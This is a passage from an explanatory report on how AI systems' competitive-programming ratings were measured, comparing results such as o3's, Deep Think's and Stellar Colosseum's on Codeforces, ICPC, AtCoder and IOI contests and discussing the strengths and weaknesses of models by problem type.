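OpenAI then built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Further reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the Codeforces rating to 1807. Rejecting every program that failed the sample tests, the simplest selection check, added 285 points and raised it to 2092. The complete selection strategy raised it to 2214, a total gain of 407 points from selection.

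For the olympiad, the model first wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It also wrote generators for random inputs and validators to check that the inputs followed the problem's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and grouped the programs by their outputs on 256 such inputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with deductions for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group. OpenAI's staff designed these steps by hand and tuned the weights on problems from previous olympiads.

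o3 learned to do some of this checking itself. OpenAI trained it with more reinforcement learning and gave it no testing procedure designed by people. On problems where a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, brute-force program and compares the two programs' outputs. In the pair-counting problem described earlier, the brute-force program would check every pair, and o3 could run both programs on many short lists.

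For the rating of 2724, OpenAI still selected programs outside the chain of thought. It generated 1,162 programs per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose the ten to submit.

Deep Think, by contrast, explored several lines of thought in parallel and could not run code in Google's test. Longer reasoning can also raise a rating. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2919 at the "high" setting and 3206 at "max", which allows more text and was trained with a weaker penalty for length. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 2816 to 3052.

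Stellar Colosseum adds a plan for dividing up the work. Lin and colleagues built it for mathematical proofs and kept the same structure for programming. The system first explores strategies until one is concrete enough to develop, then splits it into subproblems and records how they depend on each other. For one Codeforces problem, the first four subproblems established the algorithm and the fifth was to write it in C++. At difficult steps, the system generates many candidate answers and has reviewers look for errors in each. It then combines random groups of candidates and their criticisms until a single answer remains.

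The version that runs code tries its program on the sample tests and on difficult inputs that the model writes, measures time and memory, and uses any failures to revise the program. Neither version had access to the hidden tests before final grading.

### Objections to AlphaCode 2's contests

Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 Codeforces problems from 12 contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. It solved 43% of them, while the original AlphaCode solved 25% on the same platform. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants on average and placed it between Expert and Candidate Master, which would mean a rating near 1900.

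Chilli found the accounts that had submitted AlphaCode 2's programs and reconstructed one full run of the test. For each contest, Chilli calculated a score from the problems solved and the failed submissions, then found its place in the human standings. The average rating over 11 contests was 1630. This fits the claim about 85% of entrants fairly well, since OpenAI put o1's rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile. But 1630 is about 270 points below the boundary between Expert and Candidate Master.

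Chilli's main objection was to the choice of contests. Eleven were Division 2 rounds, and only one was also open to Division 1. Google DeepMind ran most of its tests in October and November 2023, but the latest contest was from June. It also skipped contest 1844, although it included 1841 and 1845. Halfway through another of the chosen contests, Codeforces announced that the round would be unrated, so many people probably stopped trying.

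None of this proves that Google DeepMind chose contests that suited its system. But using consecutive contests up to the date of the test would have answered that objection and reduced the risk of contamination, which worried Chilli.

Chilli also noticed that AlphaCode 2 depended heavily on informative sample tests. No run solved one problem rated 1200, despite many submissions, perhaps because the problem's samples did not expose wrong programs. Apart from one problem rated 3200, the hardest problems AlphaCode 2 solved were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700. Speed raised some of its results. In Round 880 it earned a rating of 2196, while human contestants who solved the same problems more slowly earned ratings as low as 1640.

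### OpenAI's simulated contests

The appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes a stricter test, for which OpenAI used 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024. All were either Division 1 rounds or rounds open to everyone. OpenAI left out one contest because it had a problem that required the program to interact with the judge, which was inconvenient to grade. During training, OpenAI had measured progress mostly on Division 2 problems, and it built this harder set once results on those problems became very strong.

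o3 had ten submissions per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests. Human contestants see only the pretest results during a round, so this gave o3 a small advantage. OpenAI considers it minor because Division 1 pretests are usually strong and o3 rarely needed many submissions. It also submitted programs for the hardest problems to Codeforces to confirm that its own judge agreed.

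For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI used this method instead of o3's own solving times to limit the advantage of speed. It notes that using o3's real thinking time, with enough computers working in parallel, would have produced a higher rating.

OpenAI then found where o3 would have placed in each contest and calculated the rating that best fit those places. To check the method, it applied it to human contestants and recovered their known ratings. o3's rating came out at 2724, which would put it among the top 200 active competitors. The best human competitors still solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

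The appendix also shows how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, which makes it possible to measure the effect of having ten chosen submissions. With them, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems. A single program picked at random would have solved about 46. The problem-based formula from earlier turns these totals into very different ratings:

| What o3 submits | Problems solved out of 102 | Problem-based estimate |
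|---|---|---|
| One program chosen at random | about 46 | about 2110 |
| Ten programs chosen by the scoring function | 73 | about 2830 |

The two figures differ by about 700 points for the same model on the same problems. Under Google's rules, o3 could have generated many programs and submitted the one it ranked highest, so its rating would probably have fallen between them.

Good selection matters most when correct programs are rare. For one problem rated 2300, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would include a correct one about 5% of the time, but o3 solved the problem with its first submission.

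### Google's test, repeated with another system

Lin and colleagues followed Google's description of the Deep Think test and also arrived at 222 problems, from 52 contests. They publish the difficulty of the problems and the formula for the rating, both of which Google's description omits. The formula is a problem-based estimate without a prior.

| Estimated problem rating | Problems |
|---|---|
| below 2000 | 59 |
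| 2000–2399 | 53 |
| 2400–2799 | 44 |
| 2800–3199 | 32 |
| 3200–3399 | 8 |
| 3400 and above | 26 |

The median problem rating is 2381 and the highest is 4599. If Google used the same formula and problem ratings, these figures and the two published results suggest that 3455 corresponds to solving about 198 of the 222 problems. The standard error would be about 60 points, close to the 66 for the invented set used earlier.

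Stellar Colosseum solved 213 problems without running code and 218 with it. Without code execution, it solved about 15 more problems than Deep Think on this estimate, and its rating was 463 points higher. The five extra problems it solved with code added another 345 points, because each additional success raises the rating more when few problems remain unsolved. The resulting rating of 4263 has a standard error of well over 100 points.

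These high ratings also depend on problem ratings having no upper limit. If the 26 hardest problems were all rated 3500, the official maximum, 213 solutions would give a rating of about 3670 and 218 about 3830. Deep Think's estimated 198 would give about 3390, so Stellar Colosseum would still be ahead, but by much less.

A rating of 4263 is above tourist's peak of 4009, but Lin and colleagues state that it is not an official contestant rating. The system worked outside a contest, without the time pressure of a round. They also don't report how much computation the Codeforces runs used, so the system may have needed far more than Deep Think to reach the higher rating.

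Most of the gain probably came from how Stellar Colosseum organised its work and how much computation it used. Stellar Colosseum and the upgraded Deep Think both used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their base model, so newer training data is an unlikely explanation.

### Which ratings can be compared?

The ratings for Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 come from one test that used the same problems and rules for all three. Stellar Colosseum's ratings are close enough to compare with Deep Think's if Google calculated its rating in a similar way. OpenAI's figures from GPT-4o to o3 can also be compared with one another, as can the three that DeepSeek published in June 2026.

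DeepSeek's June test closely resembles OpenAI's. It covers 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests, allows ten submissions and uses the same median human scores. But DeepSeek chose its ten submissions at random from 32 programs, while OpenAI used a scoring function to choose from 1,162. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore had less help than o3, yet it scored 482 points higher. *DeepSeek-V4* says the model's rating would rank 23rd among human competitors. The exact gap is uncertain because the contests and hidden tests differed, but a large improvement over o3 seems clear.

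Subtracting ratings across the other groups can be very misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best example, because several developers have tested it:

| How Gemini 3.1 Pro was used | Test | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 73 Codeforces problems | 2851 |
| The model alone | LiveCodeBench Pro | 2887 |
| Ten submissions | DeepSeek's 14 contests | 3052 |
| OpenDeepThink, one selected program | 73 Codeforces problems | 3256 |
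| Stellar Colosseum, no code execution | 222 Codeforces problems | 3918 |
| Stellar Colosseum, with code execution | 222 Codeforces problems | 4263 |

The highest rating is 1,412 points above the lowest, although the underlying model is the same. The 2887 that Google lists for LiveCodeBench Pro is on a different scale from the 3455. Google's Codeforces results include no rating for GPT-5.2, but on LiveCodeBench Pro it scored 2393, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 2439.

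Deep Think can also be roughly compared with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose rating of 3471 is nominally 16 points higher, by looking at each system's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Think led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 411 points on LiveCodeBench Pro. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads it by 419 points if DeepSeek's test stayed the same between June and September. These leads are almost equal, so the ratings are not a good reason to call either system stronger.

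DeepSeek's test may have changed, though. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 3348, up from 3206 in June, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3289, up from 3052. DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Pro in August, which probably explains at least part of its increase. If the test also became easier, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro would be smaller than 419 points.

Some developers report the share of problems solved instead of a rating, and that share cannot be placed on the Codeforces scale. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems from five ICPC contests within eight attempts.

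## How have AI systems done in live programming contests?

All the AI ratings compared so far come from past contests. Their problems had been on the web for months or longer, and the developers decided how much time a model got. In a live contest, the problems are new to everyone, and the AI system works under a clock at or near the time the humans do. These are the main results since mid-2025:

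| Date | Contest | AI system | Its result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AtCoder final, heuristic division | OpenAI | 1.655 trillion points | 1.812 trillion |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| March 2026 | three Codeforces rounds | GrandCode | first in all three | behind GrandCode |
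| July 2026 | AtCoder final, heuristic division | OpenAI | first | behind OpenAI |
| July 2026 | AtCoder final, algorithm division | OpenAI | 8300 points | 4300 |
| August 2026 | International Olympiad in Informatics | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 |

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

The ICPC World Finals are a championship for university teams. On 4 September 2025, 139 teams in Baku had five hours to solve 12 problems. Each team's three members share one computer, as Ginsburg explains. Scoring works as in the Codeforces rounds with ICPC rules, except that each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves adds 20 penalty minutes instead of ten.

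Google ran a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think remotely under ICPC rules, starting it ten minutes after the teams. Lin and Cheng report that it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a combined time of 677 minutes. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows St. Petersburg State University first with 11 problems and the University of Tokyo second with ten problems and 1116 minutes, so Gemini would have placed second. It would still have placed second if the 677 minutes are counted from its own later start, since adding ten minutes for each problem brings the total to 777.

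Gemini solved one problem, C, that no university team solved. The top two teams did not submit a program for it. The task is to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills every reservoir as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a weight. For fixed weights, dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems) finds the setting with the largest weighted flow. By the minimax theorem, the highest flow that can be guaranteed to every reservoir equals the minimum of this largest weighted flow over all weights. The largest weighted flow is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so the program finds its minimum by ternary search, which repeatedly compares two points and discards the third of the range that cannot contain the minimum.

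St. Petersburg, the best team, solved 11 problems, including the two that Gemini missed, so between them they solved every problem in the set.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. According to The Decoder, it received the problems in the same PDF format as the students, had the same five hours, and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the ninth was correct on the hardest. Eight wrong submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a team's time, but that would not have changed the ranking because no team solved all 12.

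An OpenAI researcher later told Willison that the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access. Human teams can also run their code, but they had much less computing power. Each team of three students shared one machine, while Google ran several agents with their own terminals and OpenAI ran at least two models. Neither company has said how much hardware it used.

ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but did not review the system or how it produced them. VentureBeat reported that neither company's system technically competed alongside the human teams, although the organisers supervised both.

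There is no newer World Finals result to compare with. Dubai Media Office announced in *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* that the 2026 finals would run from 15 to 20 November 2026, but ICPC now gives the dates as 4 to 9 April 2027.

### GrandCode on Codeforces

In September 2024, MikeMirzayanov announced that contestants may not use AI to work out the logic of their solutions during a Codeforces round. Entering rounds would be the most direct way to check a model's Codeforces rating, but developers who follow this rule cannot earn an official rating for a model. This may be one reason they calculate ratings from past problems.

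*GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the only claim of repeated first places in live rounds. Its system, also called GrandCode, came first in three rounds between 21 and 29 March 2026, within seven weeks of Google's announcement. The paper compares this with Deep Think's rating, which it describes as eighth place on historical problems.

GrandCode builds on Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Its main solver reasons about the problem and writes the program. A second model proposes hypotheses, which the system checks on small cases before the solver relies on them. In one problem about a list of numbers, the hypothesis was that the answer is the largest distance between the first and last appearance of the same value. The system generates many short lists, finds the true answer for each by brute force, and compares it with the answer the hypothesis gives. If the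 two differ on any list, the second model receives that counterexample and revises its hypothesis.

Another module writes test inputs, looking for ones on which two candidate programs print different outputs. When the outputs differ, at least one program must be wrong, unless the problem accepts several answers. The system keeps these inputs and submits a program only if it passes all of them. Li and colleagues tried this on 50 Codeforces problems. Programs that passed a basic set of generated tests also passed the official tests on 42 problems, and the improved tests raised this to 48. For the last two, the system needed to learn from rejected submissions, which Google's single-attempt rule would not have allowed.

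On hard problems, GrandCode also keeps training with reinforcement learning during the contest, using the problem it is working on. Google has not described Deep Think doing anything similar.

Li and colleagues give two scores for each round:

| Round | Open to | Length | Higher score | Lower score | All problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | Division 2 | 2 h | 9269 | 8334 | 51 min |
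| 1088 | Divisions 1 and 2 | 2 h 30 min | 16,511 | 15,008 | 1 h 41 min |
| 1089 | Division 2 | 2 h 15 min | 11,596 | 9506 | 57 min |

The higher score adds up points from separately made submissions and leaves out some penalties for wrong attempts. The lower score comes from a single complete set of submissions and is fairer to compare with a human contestant's. The gap is 10 to 22%, but GrandCode still ranks first in Li and colleagues' standings, which use the lower scores.

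The choice of rounds matters more. Division 2 is for contestants rated below 2100, so winning there is weak evidence that a system performs at the level of 3455. A small Nvidia model also came first in one of the simulated Division 2 rounds described earlier. Round 1088 was the only one of the three in which the strongest contestants competed officially. Winning it is impressive, and so is solving every problem with 49 minutes left. But tourist's predicted place of about 1.7 in the 2015 example means that a person rated around 3500 wins fairly often, so one victory does not distinguish a system rated 3500 from one rated 4000.

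Codeforces does not appear to have responded officially to the paper, so the account of the three rounds remains the developers' own.

### The AtCoder finals

AtCoder invites the previous year's 12 best contestants in each of two divisions to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The algorithm division has problems with exact solutions, like those on Codeforces. In the heuristic division, all contestants work on one optimisation task for which nobody expects a perfect answer, and better answers earn more points.

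OpenAI first took part in the heuristic division, in July 2025. Its system ran for ten hours without human help and under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* reports that he won by about 9.5% and called himself "barely alive" by the end. Live contests still leave some differences between humans and AI systems, including fatigue.

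Another AI system soon won a regular heuristic contest. The Japanese company Sakana AI reports that its agent, which combines models from several developers, beat 804 human participants in a live four-hour AtCoder event. The company says the agent's method did better than the one the problem setters had in mind. However, this was an open online contest that wasn't limited to the finalists.

By July 2026, the finals were no longer close. The heuristic contest lasted two days, with a night's break from submissions. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and AtCoder ran everyone's last program on new inputs after the contest. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem designed to favour humans, but OpenAI's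 system won easily. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

The algorithm final the next day is better evidence about the skill that a Codeforces rating measures. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* lists tourist as the top-ranked finalist. The problems came from maroonrk, who had a Codeforces rating of 3521 in May 2026. Contestants had seven hours for five problems and learned during the contest whether each program was correct. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* rank contestants by total score and use time only to break ties, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt. Solving a problem faster therefore earns no extra points, although it does on Codeforces.

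OpenAI's system solved everything and earned the full 8300 points. The best human score was 4300. Since no human solved C or E, the point values show that the runner-up must have solved A, B and D:

| Problem | Points | OpenAI | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved | solved |
| B | 900 | solved | solved |
| C | 1500 | solved | – |
| D | 2500 | solved | solved |
| E | 2500 | solved | – |

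The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved problems A, B and C quickly but had not solved D or E after two hours, despite several attempts. It solved D after about three hours and E later still. Psyho saw this as a sign of progress, because earlier systems either solved a problem quickly or could not solve it at all. A test with one attempt per problem would not have shown this persistence, unless the system could have found and fixed its mistakes before submitting.

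Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In earlier contests, the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. He described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little extra software that lets it use more computation per problem. It had no internet access.

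OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder ran the judging, and sponsorship does not make the problems easier. OpenAI has not published how much computation the system used. This matters for the comparison because a system with enough hardware can try many approaches to all five problems at once.

AtCoder gave OpenAI two awards titled "humanity surrenders". In a 30 July 2026 update to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), AtCoder also asked for opinions on splitting its longer heuristic contests into a human-only division and one that allows AI.

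### The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics

The IOI is for school students, so its winner may not be among the world's strongest programmers. Nearly 400 contestants competed in Tashkent in August 2026, and Xu Qiwen of China came first with 498.27 points out of 600, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

AI systems quickly caught up with human contestants at the IOI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system was at the 49th percentile in 2024, just short of a bronze medal, and that only five of the 330 human contestants did better than OpenAI's system in 2025. Nvidia's score of 535.4 in 2026 was, as far as Ginsburg knows, the first by an AI to beat the best human score on any IOI problem set.

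Nvidia ran its system during the contest, before the problems became public. It had the same two five-hour sessions as the students, with three problems in each. The system had no internet access but could run code locally. It could submit up to 50 programs per problem, at most one a minute. Each problem has subtasks, often with smaller inputs, and a program earns points for every subtask it solves. The judge reports these partial scores, so a contestant can see what still needs work.

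The system used this feedback over five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs for a problem and submitted ten that differed as much as possible. It could see the partial scores and some of the earlier programs when it wrote the next 200. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on 100 generated inputs and submitted the ten that ranked highest. In total, it wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem, and at its peak it used 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Ginsburg therefore describes the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

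A similar version scored 304 on the 2025 problems with one program per problem, below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Repeated attempts raised its score to 343.9 after the first ten submissions and 502 after all 50.

The time limit also affected the choice of model. Nvidia's team compressed the model and made other changes that let it write 3.7 times as fast, but this lowered its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points. The team judged that, with a time limit and 50 submissions, the extra programs were worth more than the lost accuracy. The slower model would have been the better choice under Google's conditions, which were one submission and no published time limit.

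The 37-point lead over Xu is not conclusive. After the contest, Nvidia ran the standard version of its procedure five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below Xu. The IOI did not supervise the live run or include its score in the official ranking.

### Do the live results support the 3455?

The February 2026 version of Deep Think did not take part in any of these contests. The most similar system that did was the Gemini 2.5 version of Deep Think in the ICPC finals, which had an older base model but could run code. Because it could run code, its second place cannot be converted into a rating for performance without tools.

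The results from other companies make a rating of 3455 easier to believe. In July 2026, OpenAI's system solved two new problems that none of the 12 finalists solved, so an AI system can reach this level without having seen the solutions. Contamination would be the obvious explanation if AI systems did well only on old problems.

That was five months after Google's announcement, however, and models were improving quickly. Minaiev said that OpenAI's models could not have solved most of the final's problems six months earlier. By his account, a leading competitor was much weaker around the time Google was testing Deep Think than it was in July. GrandCode's win in Round 1088 was closer to the announcement, but it came in a single open round, and GrandCode could run code and learn from rejected submissions.

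The wins in timed contests also don't verify Google's calculation of the 3455 rating. Google could test the February version under a time limit on Codeforces problems published after its release, and publish the result for each problem, but it has reported no such test.

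## What does the rating show about algorithmic problem solving?

A world-class contestant can typically solve a problem rated up to 2000 in about 15 minutes using only standard techniques. Problems rated from 2000 to 3000 usually combine two or more known algorithms with some mathematical reasoning. Problems rated above 3000 usually require a long, non-obvious derivation or a leap of deduction, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro*. More than 99.9% of participants cannot solve them, and even the strongest sometimes fail during the contest.

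Problems can be hard for different reasons, though. The olympiad medallists who annotated the benchmark classified its 584 problems as knowledge-heavy, logic-heavy or observation-heavy.

Knowledge-heavy problems become much easier for someone who knows the right technique. In AtCoder's "Substring 2", contestants must find the fewest bits to flip so that one binary string appears inside another. Both strings can have up to a million bits, and comparing them at every position could take 250 billion steps. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform can count the mismatches at all positions at once, with less than a thousandth of the work.

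Logic-heavy problems require a careful chain of reasoning. In the Codeforces problem "Group Projects", the task is to count the ways to divide up to 200 numbers into groups so that the differences between each group's largest and smallest member add up to at most *t*. A good program sorts the numbers and goes through them in order, keeping track of how many groups are still open and the total so far. Each time it moves to the next number, it adds the distance to that number once for every open group. The total then never decreases, so the program can ignore any total above *t*, which is at most 1000. Each part of this reasoning is fairly natural, but a mistake in any part makes the count wrong.

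Observation-heavy problems depend on noticing a fact that makes most of the work unnecessary, after which the program is short.

### A worked problem: Colouring Game

The benchmark's example of an observation-heavy problem is "Colouring Game", Codeforces problem 1704F. Each cell in a row is red or blue. Alice and Bob take turns, starting with Alice. On each of her turns, Alice paints two neighbouring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same, but at least one of his two cells must be blue. A player who cannot move loses. The program has one second to work out who wins if both play optimally, for rows of up to 500,000 cells.

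Adjacent pairs with one red and one blue cell matter most, because a player who paints such a pair also takes a cell away from the opponent. Once no such pairs are left, the players can no longer interfere with each other. Each can paint their remaining cells one at a time, so whoever has more cells left has more moves left. Painting a mixed pair removes one cell of each colour, so the difference between the red and blue counts stays the same. Alice therefore wins if the row starts with more red cells, and Bob wins if it starts with more blue ones.

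If the numbers are equal, the player who takes the last mixed pair wins, because the opponent has to move next and runs out of cells first. Either player can take any mixed pair, so the result depends only on the length of each stretch of alternating colours, such as RBRB.

Taking a pair from a stretch of *n* cells leaves two shorter stretches, with *i* and *n* − 2 − *i* cells. The Sprague–Grundy theorem, a standard result about such games, assigns each stretch a number:

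SG(n) = mex { SG(i) ⊕ SG(n − 2 − i) : 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 2 }.

Here ⊕ means adding two numbers in binary without carrying, and mex is the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. Alice wins if combining the numbers of all the stretches with ⊕ gives anything other than zero. The first few numbers are:

| Length of stretch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
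| SG | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The row RBBR has two alternating stretches of length 2, each with the number 1. Since 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, Alice loses. She takes one mixed pair and Bob takes the other. The row RBRB is a single alternating stretch of length 4, with the number 2, so Alice wins. She takes the middle pair, which leaves no mixed pair for Bob.

For 500,000 cells, this calculation would take on the order of 100 billion steps. Solving the problem depends on noticing, in a longer table of the numbers, that they repeat with a period of 34 once *n* reaches 100. A program therefore only has to calculate the numbers for short stretches, and the solution fits in about twenty lines.

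A contestant can find the period by writing a quick program that prints the table. Deep Think could not run code in Google's test, so on a problem like this it would have had to work out more than a hundred values in its chain of thought or already know the pattern. It quite possibly knew the pattern, since the game on a single stretch is called Dawson's Kayles and its period of 34 is in the literature. A solver who recognises the game needs knowledge more than observation, and a language model's training data covers far more literature than any contestant has read.

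### What went wrong in 2025

In June 2025, no model solved any problem rated above 3000 in *LiveCodeBench Pro* without tools. Results on easier problems depended heavily on the type of problem. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2116 overall and above grandmaster level in combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming, but only about 1500 on interactive problems, where a program has to query the judge for information.

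Most models had ratings below 1500 on game theory problems, greedy problems (solved by taking the option that looks best at each step) and constructive problems (which ask for any object that meets certain conditions). They also did badly on problems with many special cases. Human contestants' ratings varied less across problem types.

The medallists then went through 125 failed submissions from o3-mini, another OpenAI model, and 125 from people with similar ratings. They found 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic in o3-mini's programs than in the human ones, but 25 fewer in implementing that logic. All the mistakes in initialising variables and formatting output came from people. However, o3-mini could not test its programs on the sample inputs, and 45 more of them failed on those inputs than human programs did.

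Both sets contain only failures, so a solver that rarely makes coding mistakes will have a larger share of conceptual ones. The comparison shows what kind of mistake o3-mini tended to make when it failed, but it doesn't show that its ideas were worse overall than those of equally rated people.

Longer reasoning helped more on some topics than on others. In combinatorics, DeepSeek-R1 was rated almost 1400 points above DeepSeek V3, which does not reason before answering, but the gain in game theory was among the smallest. The medallists did not determine whether chain-of-thought methods are inherently limited on observation-heavy problems or whether better reasoning would eventually improve results greatly.

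With ten attempts instead of one, the rating of o4-mini at medium effort rose from 1793 to 2334, but it still solved none of the hard problems. Game theory, greedy problems and case work were among the five problem types with the largest gains, probably because a good guess is often enough to solve them. Deep Think can also explore several guesses, but it has to select one without help from the judge.

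### Newer results by problem type

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released late in 2025, solved a few of the hard problems in the results that Yang and colleagues published in March 2026. Each model solved 5.9% of those from the first quarter of 2025. On those from the second quarter, GPT-5.2 solved 23.1% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 7.7%. The percentages fit sets of 17 and 13 problems, so GPT-5.2 apparently solved four hard problems in all and Gemini 3 Pro two.

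Nemotron-Cascade 2, a much smaller model, ranked high in several Division 1 rounds. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 paper reports that the model remained weak on constructive problems, interactive problems and problems that need a hypothesis-driven idea. The paper gives no figures by problem type, but the medallists had found much the same weaknesses nine months earlier.

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on interactive problems. It contains 322 of them, collected from Codeforces and other contests. In a simple example, the judge hides a list of eight zeros and ones, and the program has to find the position of the third zero. The program may ask for the sum of any stretch of the list, but only a limited number of times. It can find the answer in three questions by halving the range of possible positions each time.

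| Difficulty | Gemini 3 Pro, one attempt | Gemini 3 Pro, five attempts | GPT-5.2, one attempt | GPT-5.2, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.3% | 96.1% | 74.2% | 92.1% |
| Medium | 51.2% | 71.6% | 53.0% | 69.0% |
| Hard | 36.7% | 59.7% | 34.0% | 49.2% |
| All | 55.4% | 75.2% | 54.2% | 70.5% |

The large gain from extra attempts suggests that the models could often find a workable approach. About 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures were wrong answers. Another 12% came from breaking the rules for communicating with the judge, and 12% from making too many queries. When Li and colleagues revealed the hidden data, the models solved more problems, but wrong answers were still the main cause of failure, so the difficulty lies partly in the interaction and partly in the algorithms.

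On ordinary problems, the pattern is less consistent. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 47% of the hard graph problems but 20% of the hard dynamic programming ones, although dynamic programming had been a strength in 2025. These percentages are consistent with 15 problems of each type, which would make the difference only four problems. The study also compares raw success rates, and dynamic programming problems tend to have high ratings.

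Another experiment separates having the idea from writing the program. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), GPT-5 solved 11 of the 29 hardest problems (37.9%) unaided and 18 (62.1%) when given a correct explanation of the solution. Missing or wrong ideas therefore explain many of its failures, but it failed on the other 11 problems even with the right idea. Implementation was evidently harder for GPT-5 on these problems than the 2025 analysis of o3-mini would suggest.

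Easier problems no longer distinguish the best models. In *PerfArena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 99% of the tests on the hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions. Models can still fail on new variants. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method for turning problems that models already solve into harder ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 62.6% of a set of 64 such variants and 27 difficult originals. A difficulty filter made low scores likely, so the result does not show how often a small change makes a model fail.

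### Does 3455 refute the 2025 verdict?

The medallists concluded in 2025 that models owed their high performance largely to precise implementation and tools, not to superior reasoning. Deep Think's rating contradicts part of this. If Google's test resembled the reconstruction by Lin and colleagues, a rating of 3455 means that Deep Think solved about 198 of the 222 problems. Only 188 are rated below 3200, so Deep Think must have solved at least ten rated 3200 or higher, where the 2025 models had solved none.

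Deep Think had no tools, so tools cannot explain the rating. Precise coding cannot explain success on problems where the hard part is finding the algorithm. For example, a flawless implementation of the slow method for Colouring Game would still exceed the time limit. Contamination remains possible, but OpenAI's success on new problems in the 2026 AtCoder final reduces the need for that explanation.

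The rating shows much less about performance on particular types of problem. Constructive problems make up 21% of *LiveCodeBench Pro*, and the same share of Google's set would be about 47 problems. Deep Think could have failed 24 of those, solved everything else and received the same rating, because a problem-based estimate counts only the total solved.

The hardest problems may also tend to be of types that suit language models. In the benchmark, dynamic programming problems have an average rating of 2431 and combinatorics problems 2423, compared with 1708 for greedy problems and 1578 for ad hoc ones, which fit no standard technique. A rating near 3455 depends mostly on the hardest problems, so a model could reach it while being unreliable on simpler problems that require an unusual observation.

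The 2025 finding that models cannot solve the hardest problems is therefore out of date. The finding that they are better at some types of problem than others may still apply to Deep Think, but Google has not published the breakdown by type and difficulty needed to check this.

### Does the skill carry over to software engineering?

Contest problems are smaller than most programming jobs and specify the task more completely. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built from longer contests, notes that short Codeforces rounds leave little room for problems that need a large, complex program. A software engineer often has to read an existing codebase, decide what the request means and make the change without breaking anything else.

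If contest ratings predicted performance on software work well, models should rank similarly in contests and on software benchmarks. In February 2026, Google published results for several models on software benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real issues in open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers command-line tasks such as configuring a system.

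| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Codeforces test | 2352 | 2512 | – | – |
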